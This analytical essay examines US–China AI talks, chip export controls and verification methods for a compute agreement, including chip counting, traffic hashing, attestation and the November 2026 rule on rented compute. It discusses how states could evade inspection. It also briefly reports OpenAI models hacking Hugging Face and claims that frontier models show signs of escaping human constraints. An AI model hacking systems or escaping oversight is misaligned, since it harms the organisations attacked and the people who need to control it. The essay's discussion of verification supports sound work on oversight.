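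China has also shown some interest in shared rules. The fullest list of proposals comes from Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to the state broadcaster. Its Chinese-language post *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* cites a person on the Chinese side of the negotiations, who said that time had been short in September and that the two governments planned to take up specific issues in November. The account suggests that the governments first define what counts as a serious risk or a severe loss of control over a model, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and in how much detail, and what should happen if one side fails to report. It also calls for more countries to have a voice.

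A penalty for failing to report would go well beyond an exchange of views. It would still depend on each government's honesty, because a country that hid an incident would be penalized only if someone else found out. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

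The American side has not proposed much more. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Each country could do that without testing the other's models or sharing its own test results.

Neither the September list nor Xinhua's account of the November meeting mentions verification or compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council in September that countries should begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify each other's commitments. Roytburg points out that the American proposal for incident alerts resembles another part of Amodei's plan. Beijing has agreed to a channel for those alerts but has not publicly taken up his idea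 of mutual verification.

Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In September 2024 a group that included Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, signed a statement in Venice with Western colleagues. It called for research into verification methods and suggested that states might eventually use them to check each other's declarations of large training runs. Such checks are close to what a compute agreement would need, but the scientists were speaking for themselves.

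Chinese AI companies have made only voluntary promises. In December 2024, the same month as the controls on memory, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through an industry association. They promised to test their models for risks but made no promise to admit foreign inspectors to their data centres.

### Has anyone asked Chinese officials?

There appears to be no published survey or interview study of Chinese officials on whether chip controls have changed their view of inspection. Yuyuan Tantian interviewed people involved in US–China contacts, including a former OpenAI engineer, the California state senator Jerry McNerney and a leading participant in unofficial talks. It concluded that the prospects for cooperation were better than a few months earlier, and McNerney suggested that California could move first if Washington was slow. But the report does not give the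 number of interviewees or a common set of questions, and people who work on such contacts are likely to be more hopeful than most.

Simulation exercises are also only indirectly relevant. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues (2024) studied 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players act as governments and companies developing advanced AI. They concluded from four years of facilitators' observations that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. They did not compare games with and without chip controls to see whether the controls affected willingness to accept inspectors. Even that comparison would be weak evidence about Xi, because players would only be imagining what he would do.

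A better study would show Chinese policy advisers the same inspection terms under different assumptions about chip policy and ask which terms their government would accept. The advisers might answer less candidly than the officials Medeiros interviewed, who were explaining decisions China had already made.

### What else could explain the talks?

Growing fear of AI could have kept the talks going whatever Washington did about chips. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. MacCarthy cites a recent report on frontier AI safety, by a committee affiliated with China's internet regulator, that assesses threats in much the same terms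 as Western researchers do. He thinks China is ready to broaden its earlier focus on controlling content to include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI.

The content of the talks fits this explanation. A government that worries about runaway models wants to hear quickly when another country's model escapes, and an incident channel could provide that warning. The same fear might eventually make inspection more attractive to Beijing, because it would want to know what American companies were training.

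Trade bargaining explains the setting of the talks better. China's commerce ministry described the September discussion as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who set up the formal dialogue, also negotiate on tariffs. George Chen, a consultant interviewed by Ng, thinks the two governments may begin with relatively easy subjects, such as farm trade, to have results to show. He considers AI harder, but an AI dialogue that commits neither side to anything could serve the same purpose. In that case China's interest in the talks might not outlast the trade truce.

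China may also have become more willing to talk because its models have caught up. Camp and Bachman say the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 intensified the competition. A country close to the frontier loses less from equal limits than one far behind. The United States also has more reason to talk to a country whose models could hurt it, and Bessent complained after Shenzhen about "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

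This last explanation conflicts with the leverage argument, under which China would become more interested in limits as it falls behind. The record fits both, because China is far behind in chips but only months behind in models.

### Which side does the record support?

People who think the controls have made China less willing to accept checks can point to what Chinese officials say about the controls. Chinese diplomats protested in Geneva, Guo called the November rule a breach of consensus, and Yuyuan Tantian suspected that the safety talks themselves were a form of containment. A government that thinks this way has reason to distrust inspectors. MacCarthy also says the controls push China towards self-sufficiency. After four years of controls, China has not publicly offered to let anyone check its compute.

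But China may have made no offer to accept checks because nobody asked for one. Trump told the UN in September that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. Days after Xi's visit, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because that would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). A Chinese official who favoured inspection would have struggled to explain to colleagues why China should volunteer for it.

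Defenders of the controls can reply that no chip measure has visibly ended the AI talks, and that the talks have become more concrete, moving from a principle about nuclear weapons in 2024 to an incident channel in 2026. They can also cite *Why Beijing isn’t taking the bait with Trump* (Hass, 2026), which finds that Beijing has remained wary despite Trump's conciliatory gestures. If those gestures have won little trust, easing the controls might not win much either. However, Hass notes that the administration was taking competitive actions at the same time, so Beijing has not had a clear chance to respond to conciliation alone.

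The defenders' evidence is about talks, and China gives up very little by talking. In the earlier condition for joining an agreement, c is close to zero for a meeting, so China would attend even if it wanted no American chips and did not believe American promises. Inspections could have a high c, so continued talks don't show that the controls have made a compute agreement more likely. No Chinese official has publicly offered a safety commitment in return for chips.

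The record counts against the claim that chip controls make dialogue with China impossible. There is much less evidence on whether they affect China's willingness to accept inspections, but it slightly favours critics of the controls. Fear of containment gives China a specific reason to keep inspectors out, and no public evidence suggests that the chip shortage has made it more willing to let them in. This assessment would change if a Chinese negotiator offered to open even one data centre in exchange for a stated number of chips.

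## What could inspectors check, and what would each side give away?

Suppose the United States and China agreed to notify each other before training any AI model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for international agreements on AI. Four would ban training runs above a threshold, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations depending on the proposal, and three of those would also license or monitor smaller runs. Requiring only notice at 10^26 is therefore fairly lenient.

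Breaking this rule in secret would not take many chips. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed on 8-bit numbers would need about 1.4 million days to perform 10^26 operations, so 10,000 of them could do it in about five months. Epoch AI estimates that China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If inspectors had accounted for 99% of them, the remaining 20,000 or so could still have completed an undeclared run of that size in about ten weeks.

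*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors would have to confirm that a country described its declared work accurately, that this work obeyed the rule, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that the country has no large group of undeclared chips. A government that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check, so strong checks elsewhere would not make up for a weak one.

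Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the fullest estimates of how soon each check could be ready. They assume that governments would be as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of their figures. The estimates date from late 2024. AI tools may have shortened some of the engineering since then, but they probably haven't shortened the time two rivals need to trust a device.

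### Counting chips and sites

Each government would begin by declaring its large data centres and the chips in them, and would update the list whenever chips moved. The list would prove little by itself, but inspectors could test it. Scher and Thiergart think such a registry could be running in less than a year.

The list would also be less sensitive than a description of what the chips were doing, because it would contain no models or algorithms. A rival could use it to choose military targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The manufacturer's serial numbers could expose China's smuggling routes, so inspectors might attach new tags and ignore those numbers.

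Inspectors would then visit sites and count a random sample of chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates visits as highly effective but also as the most invasive of the ten methods it compares. Visits can also fail if inspectors are shown fake equipment. In 2026 American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of using dummy servers to mislead inspectors, so inspectors need to test equipment as well as read its labels. Between visits, they could use cameras and jointly guarded gates to check for chips leaving. Scher and Thiergart estimate under a year for counting and under two years for the gates.

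Tracking new chips from the factory is easier than finding them later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that monitors follow each AI chip from fabrication through sale to installation, and that any factory they cannot monitor stop making AI chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds surveillance for new factories and checks that new chips contain any agreed controls. Fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced AI chips, and Scher and Thiergart think inspections of them could start within a year.

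Counting chips at the factory would reveal how many a company makes and probably what share of them work, which American officials would like to know about SMIC and Huawei. For the United States, the difficulty would be that TSMC makes most American AI chips in Taiwan. Someone acceptable to Beijing would have to count them there, which would raise the question of Taiwan's status.

None of this finds existing chips that nobody declared. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program searching satellite images found every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, and missed every smaller one. They conclude that inspectors could not rule out that a government had hidden a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Even a site at the low end of that range would be big enough to violate the sample rule.

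Whistleblower programmes and interviews might reveal what satellites miss, and they need little new technology. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, any of whom could have noticed something wrong. But a Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project to foreigners would take an enormous risk, and as AI does more of the work, fewer people will know about each training run.

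### Checking what the chips did

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to learn whether any were used in an undeclared run. One way is to record everything that enters or leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that computes a hash of the traffic, which is a short code calculated from the data. The data cannot be worked out from the hash, but anyone who later receives the data can confirm that it gives the same hash.

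The inspectors receive only the hashes. Later they pick some at random, and the country being inspected sends the matching data to a secure facility, which checks the data without showing it to the inspectors. If a share p of the records is false, k random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 3,200 checks, inspectors would have a 96% chance of catching a country that had misreported one record in a thousand.

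Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, though a device fit for a treaty would need much more testing. The gateway is meant to stop a country from secretly getting the results of undeclared work out of a data centre. It does not directly stop the work, it depends on guards to ensure the site has no other connection, and it does nothing about undeclared sites.

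Inspectors could also limit what a site can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest arranging chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. They estimate this would take one to two years. The site could still run text models for users, but it would be very inefficient for a large training run. Inspectors could examine the wiring without seeing any code. The arrangement would suit only sites that a country declares for serving users, and better methods of training across slow connections could defeat it.

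Inspectors could use power sensors to roughly check a site's total compute use, by comparing the electricity it used with what its declared work should have needed. The readings would reveal little beyond how busy and how efficient the chips are. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing and installing the sensors would take one to three years, partly because precise measurement might require one on every chip. Using one per rack would be cheaper but less accurate. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a 10% error would leave as much compute unexplained as 10,000 chips running full time.

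There is little evidence on how accurately software can detect AI training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has recognised training from power use and similar signals with 95% accuracy, but only when the operator cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to evade detection, and no published study gives a false-alarm rate for power monitoring.

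Re-running parts of a training run would provide much more detailed evidence. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the code and data. Inspectors choose a segment at random, and a separate data centre repeats it to check whether it leads from one saved copy to the next. Inspectors also have to confirm that the run did not continue earlier, undeclared training. The method can show how large a declared run was, but it requires access to the model, code and data, which are almost everything a rival would want to steal.

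So the computers that repeat the work need unusual protection. Under Baker and colleagues' design, the inspecting country supplies and secures the machines, while the country being inspected controls the building and everything that leaves it. The only information to leave might be whether the declaration was correct. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a data centre both sides trust would take one to six years, and the re-running method one to five. American companies have the better models, so the United States would lose more from a leak from these computers, while China would probably lose more from a count of its chip production.

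### Checks inside the hardware

Inspectors could check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to a server at a known location. The server sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the area. The location is approximate and the method doesn't show what the chip is computing, but it could confirm that registered chips had not left the country or region where they were supposed to be.

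Avellar and Grunewald say this method could be working in about a year, with the chip software costing under $1 million and the servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing a version, reportedly for its Blackwell chips first, and the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require location checks on exported chips. Scher and Thiergart earlier estimated two to four years, but they assume that the chip's owner is a powerful state that will try to extract the secret key. A tool for catching smugglers is useful even if it only makes smuggling more expensive.

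Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the secure processors that Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse want to put beside AI chips, would go much further. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the chip and the processor in one enclosure that would erase their secret keys if someone opened it. The processor could sign a statement that a model's training stayed below 10^26 operations without revealing the exact number, or block a larger run until the developer gave notice.

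Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor might block the chip unless it installs an update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months. China would want to be sure Washington could not withhold the update on its own.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that these devices would take two to five years. Inspectors could fit some versions to existing chips, which would be faster than replacing the chips. Ansari is more cautious about meters built into chips, citing an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough chips have them. If work began in January 2027, enough chips would have meters sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Funding has been small for the size of the task. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for flexible guarantees in 2024.

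All these methods depend on hardware that one side may not trust. If Nvidia built the security features, China would have to believe that they did nothing else, and the United States would have to believe that they still worked after years in Chinese hands. With a Huawei chip, the positions would be reversed. According to a 2026 survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues, no single technique can assure a buyer that a capable adversary has not altered a chip during design or manufacture.

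Ansari responds by asking for less than perfect security. A container with an IAEA seal can still be broken into, but the seal shows inspectors that someone has done so. A chip enclosure that reliably showed signs of tampering could do the same, provided inspectors could visit and examine it.

### What denial changes

Features built into American chips don't cover Huawei's chips. Huawei has introduced or announced its own version of confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is using it and can produce a signed report of the software the chip is running. Huawei could presumably add location checks too. But to rely on these features, the United States would have to trust Huawei's keys, after years of telling other governments not to trust the company's equipment.

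A separate supply chain also leaves inspectors without foreign sales records. When SMIC makes chips for Huawei and Huawei sells them to Alibaba, all the records are in China. Epoch AI's error range for Huawei's 2026 output extends several hundred thousand H100-equivalents above its central estimate. Inspectors could not narrow that range enough without monitoring Chinese factories, including those that make memory and assemble the finished chips.

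Supporters of denial can reply that a small stock is easier to check. If inspectors miss 1% of China's compute, about 20,000 H100-equivalents go uncounted. The United States has about nine times as much compute, so missing 1% there would leave about 180,000 uncounted. Scher and Thiergart add that export controls concentrate compute in fewer countries, which makes monitoring easier because fewer governments have to agree to it.

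However, denial also leads to smuggling. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggled chips is more than a hundred times the number required for the sample violation. If the same chips had arrived under licence, China would have more recorded compute, but inspectors would know roughly how much. Denial makes verification easier only if it reduces the number of chips without a reliable record, and so far it has probably increased that number.

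Denying China chips also affects how it would see the inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald designed their methods to help BIS catch violations of American export controls, and they hope that experience using these methods will support later agreements on AI. They propose, for example, picking chips at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a place such as a US embassy. This is a clever way to catch smugglers, but nobody proposes the same check on US companies, which would require a company such as Microsoft to send its chips to a Chinese embassy.

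Chinese regulators have already shown suspicion of location tracking. If they first meet a technology as a way to enforce a ban on China, they are unlikely to welcome it later as a neutral part of a treaty. Petrie and colleagues expect flexible guarantees to be developed mainly because of export controls and companies' wish to protect their models. Denial might therefore bring the devices sooner, but give them a reputation that makes China less willing to use them.

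But good verification could reduce the need to deny China chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that if suppliers could confirm how buyers used exported chips, governments could replace bans on whole countries with narrower rules. That would give China a reason to help develop the checks, as long as it believed Washington would relax the bans once the checks worked.

### What could both sides build together?

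The methods differ a great deal in how much each side would have to take on trust.

| Method | Whose equipment must the other side trust? | Could both sides build and inspect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting at sites and factories | Very little beyond cameras and seals | Yes, with joint or neutral teams |
| Network gateway | No single processor that both must trust | Yes, and each side can watch the other's parts |
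| Power sensors | Simple sensors | Yes, and either side could take random samples apart |
| Re-running sampled work | The inspecting side's computers, in a building the inspected side controls | Partly, since each side secures something different |
| Location by response time | The chip's secret key and the servers | The servers, yes; the key, only with access to the chip's design and manufacture |
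| Flexible guarantees | The added processor and its enclosure | In principle, with open designs and monitored factories |

Separate devices have a big advantage over features inside an AI chip because engineers can keep them simple, publish the design and replace them if someone finds a flaw. A flaw in the AI chips might be impossible to repair, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. Separate devices also work with any manufacturer's chips, so the same type of power sensor could monitor Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia and Nvidia chips in Texas.

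The network gateway may be the best candidate for a joint project. An optical splitter, a passive component that copies a light signal, lets the inspected country see exactly which hashes the inspectors receive. Each government could build half of the equipment. They could then install it at one small data centre in each country and invite each other's engineers to attack it. They could do this before agreeing on any limit, and neither would need to reveal a frontier model.

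Such a trial would make declared data centres easier to check, but finding undeclared chips would remain the hardest part. China could help most with that by giving inspectors access to its chip factories, which it would be unlikely to do while the United States could use what they learned to tighten its export controls.

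## Could China rent computing power instead of owning chips?

A Chinese company can use advanced American chips without bringing them into China. It can rent time on a server in Malaysia, for example, send its code and data there, and receive a trained model or answers for its users. The server's owner knows who is paying, can measure how much computing the customer uses, and can end the service at any time. Renting therefore gives the company conditional access, with no need for inspectors in China to monitor the rented chips.

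Chinese companies already rent a lot of computing power. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how companies such as Singapore-based Megaspeed put Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars into data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing power to large Chinese technology companies. In October 2026, IFP estimated that compute rented abroad could make up about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Even on that estimate, conditions on renting would not affect the other two-thirds or so of China's compute.

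### An idea borrowed from banks

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposed that companies renting out large amounts of compute verify who their customers are, as banks must under Know Your Customer rules. The American government would set a compute threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers. Providers would keep records on customers above it and report risky ones. Egan and Heim saw two advantages over controls on chip sales: a government could decide how much compute a customer got, and it could suspend access at any time.

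*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader role for cloud providers, who would keep records, protect AI systems from theft, verify what customers were doing and act against those who broke the rules. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed requiring identity checks on foreign cloud customers, but it left office without finalizing the rule.

One legal obstacle was that BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A company that could not ship an H100 to Beijing could therefore rent one to a customer there. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government restrict cloud access directly, according to the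 Korean news site iNews24. The bill had not become law when the administration issued its own rule in November.

The purpose of customer checks has also changed. Egan and Heim hoped that knowing more about customers would allow narrower export controls, while Avellar and Grunewald mainly want the checks to help BIS enforce existing controls.

### Checking the customer and the work

Suppose a developer asks a Malaysian data centre for 5,000 H100s for three months and says it wants to train a weather model. The provider first screens the developer by collecting registration documents and checking names against American blacklists. It also traces ownership to the ultimate parent, because a blacklisted company would probably apply through a new firm with a harmless name. Avellar and Grunewald rate thorough screening as moderately effective and not invasive. But screening happens only before the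 sale, so it won't reveal whether an approved customer later passes the service on to someone else.

The provider can also compare the stated use with the customer's business. A weather model is plausible for a meteorological company but probably not for a new furniture importer. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check's effectiveness as low. It depends on public records, which a dishonest customer with enough time can make look legitimate.

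A usage threshold then determines how closely the provider has to check each customer. The threshold can apply to the number of chips, which limits how fast a customer can work, or to total operations over months, which limits how much work it does overall. Most proposed treaties would restrict the total, but a provider can see only the part done on its own chips. Our developer could rent 500 chips from each of ten providers, much as money launderers split deposits to stay under reporting limits, and only a register shared among providers would show the combined use. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much capacity each cloud company has supplied to each customer. They rate these audits as moderately effective but relatively invasive, and nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls.

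The provider can try to classify the work without reading the customer's data. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, exchanging results at regular intervals. When a company runs a model for users, the load rises and falls with the time of day, and separate groups of chips exchange little data. Heim, Egan and colleagues argued that providers already have most of the information they need to distinguish the two.

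The evidence for this is thin, since the 95% accuracy that Ansari cites came from operators who were cooperating. Training a model is also becoming harder to distinguish from running it for users. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding the successes, and for much of that time the chips do the same work as when they answer users.

### What attestation can prove

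Attestation lets the provider check what software a server has loaded without guessing from traffic. A chip that supports it contains a secret key from the manufacturer. As the server starts, it computes a hash of each piece of software before running it. A monitor sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number and the hashes. The signature shows that the report came from a genuine chip, and the random number shows that the report is new. The monitor then compares the hashes with those of programs it has approved.

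Providers usually combine attestation with confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's code and data in memory so that the data centre's staff can't read them. The host learns which program is running but can't see the customer's model.

How much this proves depends on the program. Somebody has to study the program first, because a hash shows only that the software is the same as before. If the monitor has studied a program that answers questions with a model it cannot change, a valid report shows that the customer was running that program on those chips and not training. For a training customer, the approved program could count operations and stop at an agreed total.

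Attestation can't show what a model will be used for. A developer can use the same training program to build a model that finds software flaws for a bank or for an intelligence agency, and the program's hash will be identical in both cases. A hash of the training data can show which data the customer used, but a monitor who has never seen the data won't know what is in it. The server's reports don't cover what happens to the finished model after the customer downloads it. Each report also covers only the chips that signed it, so the developer might be doing something different in another data centre.

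A conditional system could therefore verify a limit on the amount of training, or a rule allowing only approved software, more reliably than it could verify "civilian use". Even then, the owner of the building has physical access to the machines and could tamper with them. In October 2025, TEE.fail showed that equipment costing under $1,000, connected between a processor and its memory, could extract Intel's attestation keys. An attacker with those keys can forge attestation reports. Confidential computing would protect a Chinese customer from a curious technician, but less reliably from an intelligence agency that had the host's help.

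### The rule of November 2026

The American government extended its chip controls to rented compute with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The rule does not declare that renting is an export. Instead, it requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to a Chinese company, directly or through someone else. Its main terms are:

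- Threshold: compute is significant above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which is the TPP of all the chips involved added together.
- Linked data centres: the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, according to Morrison Foerster.
- Headquarters test: a customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The same test covers Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo.
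- Case-by-case review: BIS considers each application individually, with no presumption of denial.
- Change of use: a data centre that already has its chips and later begins providing significant compute to Chinese companies also needs a licence.
- 90-day deadline: data centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions".
- Recommender systems: no licence is necessary for commercial programs that choose which products or videos to show people, because BIS thinks they pose less of a threat.

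The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

The headquarters test is older than the rest. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains that BIS introduced it in November 2023 for companies that wanted to own chips. It is easy to apply to a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. But it depends on a customer's nationality rather than its conduct, so careful and reckless Chinese developers face the same requirement. An American developer renting the same chips faces neither the threshold nor the licence requirement.

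The rule distinguishes between kinds of work only in its exception for recommender systems. The exception helps companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which earn much of their money by recommending videos and products. But it also requires someone to tell recommenders from language models, which can run on the same chips. A customer could use the chips to rank videos during the day and train a chatbot at night. An attested list of approved recommender programs would be a fairly easy way to prevent that, and a modest test of whether workload rules are practical.

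The main threat to an operator whose chips are already abroad is that it will get no more of them. An operator that expects to buy Nvidia's next generation will take this seriously, but one that plans to run its old chips until they wear out has less to fear. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so a court might eventually have to decide what the law required of data centres before November.

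### How much computing fits under the threshold?

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so 12,000,000 TPP equals roughly 760 H100s. That is less than a tenth of the roughly 10,000 H200s, which have about the same TPP, that ByteDance and Tencent each reportedly received.

Dividing TPP by the bit length of the numbers gives trillions of operations a second. For 16-bit numbers, 12,000,000 TPP is 750,000 trillion operations a second. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so it is reasonable to assume they average 40% of top speed. At that rate, they would perform about 8 × 10^23 operations in 30 days, and a run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years.

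The answer changes with the number format:

| Chips at the threshold | Number format | Operations in 30 days at 40% | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 H100s | 16-bit | 7.8 × 10^23 | 10.6 years |
| 760 H100s | 8-bit | 1.6 × 10^24 | 5.3 years |
| 220 B300s | 4-bit | 3.1 × 10^24 | 2.6 years |

The last row is optimistic, because training a large model entirely in 4-bit arithmetic is difficult and chips often fall further short of their top speed at low precision. If the chips reached only 20% of their top speed, all the times in the table would double. Under any of these assumptions, a customer that stays below the threshold at one site can't train at the 10^26 scale soon enough to compete.

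A cluster of 760 chips could still do useful work. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the final training of its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. At that rate, 760 chips would need about five months. They would pass 10^24 operations in 19 days using 8-bit numbers, or 39 days using 16-bit ones. That is the strictest of the treaty thresholds that Koopmanschap and Barten list, and a treaty that set it as a limit would forbid a run that the American rule allows without a licence.

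The linked-centre provision exists because customers can rent in several places. Twenty unconnected sites, each just under the threshold, would together have about 15,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^26 operations on 8-bit numbers in a little over three months. Training one model across them would be slow and awkward, and BIS might argue that the customer had linked the sites by doing so. But the customer could run separate experiments at each site without linking them, and developers use a lot of their compute for experiments.

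### Is the rule denial or a conditional system?

BIS (2026) announced the rule as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions, and the text refers to restrictions that will "undermine" Chinese companies' ability to use American chips to train advanced models. If officials apply that test, a Chinese developer can't improve its chances by behaving well, because they would object to the training itself.

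The licensing procedure, however, favours renting over owning. In January 2026, BIS kept its presumption of denial for chips going to Chinese-owned companies outside China. A Chinese company that wants its own H200s in Malaysia therefore faces that presumption, while a Malaysian company that wants to rent the same chips to it is reviewed without the presumption.

The rule already contains several parts that a conditional system would need. It requires data centres to identify their customers, sets a measurable threshold, lets officials attach terms to a licence and exempts one class of work. But its summary does not list commitments that would earn a Chinese customer approval.

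Lenders have made the rule stricter in practice than it is on paper. Citigroup and JPMorgan added export-control terms to a loan for Bridge Data Centres (Dina, 2026, *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*). Faisal, citing Bloomberg, puts that loan at $6.6 billion and says the clause could let the lenders declare a default (2026, *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*). Faisal counts four loans worth $7.8 billion that faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, although reportedly no bank had cancelled one. By early December, lenders were increasingly asking borrowers to show American export licences before they could draw money for chips (The News International, 2026, *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres*).

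Analysts at S&P Global Ratings expected this caution to outlast the rule, Faisal reports. If they are right, Washington could approve a Chinese customer and the data centre could still fail to get financing. Banks were similarly cautious about countries that had just come off sanctions lists. A promise of rented compute would therefore have to reassure lenders as well as Beijing.

For now the rule comes close to denying access above the threshold, but officials could use its licensing procedure to grant conditional access without rewriting the rule. The licences they grant or refuse around 17 February will be better evidence of how they will use it than the text is. If BIS approved a Malaysian provider on condition that its Chinese customers kept training runs below a stated size and submitted attestation reports, it would have tied access to American chips to AI safety, which the H20 and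 H200 offers never did.

### Who can switch it off?

The power to suspend access, which Egan and Heim counted as an advantage, benefits the supplier. A government that allowed the sale of 10,000 chips can refuse to license more, but the buyer keeps the chips it has. A customer that only rents may lose all its access within hours. The ability to suspend access makes the United States more willing to provide compute, but it also lowers q, the chance that China's access lasts.

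The November rule showed Chinese companies that this risk is real. It took effect three days after BIS released it, and the public could comment only afterwards. ABC News reported that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that everyone in China would have less advanced compute to work with, "no matter when you actually started leasing", and that training Tencent's next models would probably take longer.

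Yet Chinese companies were trying to reserve more capacity abroad just days before the rule came out, according to three unnamed Reuters sources cited in Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). A company can reasonably take the risk, since it needs compute this year and keeps whatever models it has finished. A government planning a chip industry for the next decade has more to fear from depending on foreign compute. But Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, so it seems to tolerate training abroad as long as Huawei keeps its domestic customers. It may therefore object less to renting than to imports.

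Renting from a neutral host would only partly protect China from a cut-off if the chips were American. The November rule applies to data centres "wherever located", and Washington could deny the host new chips, spare parts and software support. But it could not turn off ordinary chips already running in someone else's building. China could therefore lose computing power gradually rather than suddenly, provided that the host's government and banks resisted American pressure. They would resist more easily if the United States had promised in writing not to penalise them for serving approved customers.

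The parties could also share the power to suspend a customer by requiring two of three digital keys, held by the United States, China and an international agency. Neither government could then suspend a customer alone, and China could not protect a violator if the other two agreed to act. Engineers know how to build such a system, but whoever hosts the chips could still cut off their electricity. The dispute over who controls suspensions would also become a dispute over who holds the third key, and the two governments would argue about that for a long time.

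Notice periods cost less and address the fear that the provider will cut the customer off in the middle of a training run. With 90 days' notice, most customers could finish their current run, or at least save their work and move. The 90-day deadline in the November rule gives existing customers something like this, though probably not by design. But 90 days is far too long to give a customer who is cheating, because 10,000 H100s could get well over halfway through a 10^26 run in that time. An agreement could allow immediate suspension, with a quick review by outsiders, when attestation fails or usage exceeds the limit. It could require long notice for suspension for any other reason, including a dispute over trade or Taiwan.

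Confidential computing makes it harder for the host to copy a Chinese company's model, but it doesn't keep the service running. It might make a cut-off more damaging, because a customer that trusts the encryption will move more of its important work abroad.

China could also protect itself by running hospitals, banks and government services on Chinese chips at home and renting foreign chips only for training, where an interruption would delay work but not shut down essential services. This is close to the division Beijing has tried to impose on its companies. It would make renting tolerable with a much weaker American promise, but Washington could then threaten China only with a delay, and might not get much restraint in return for withdrawing that threat.

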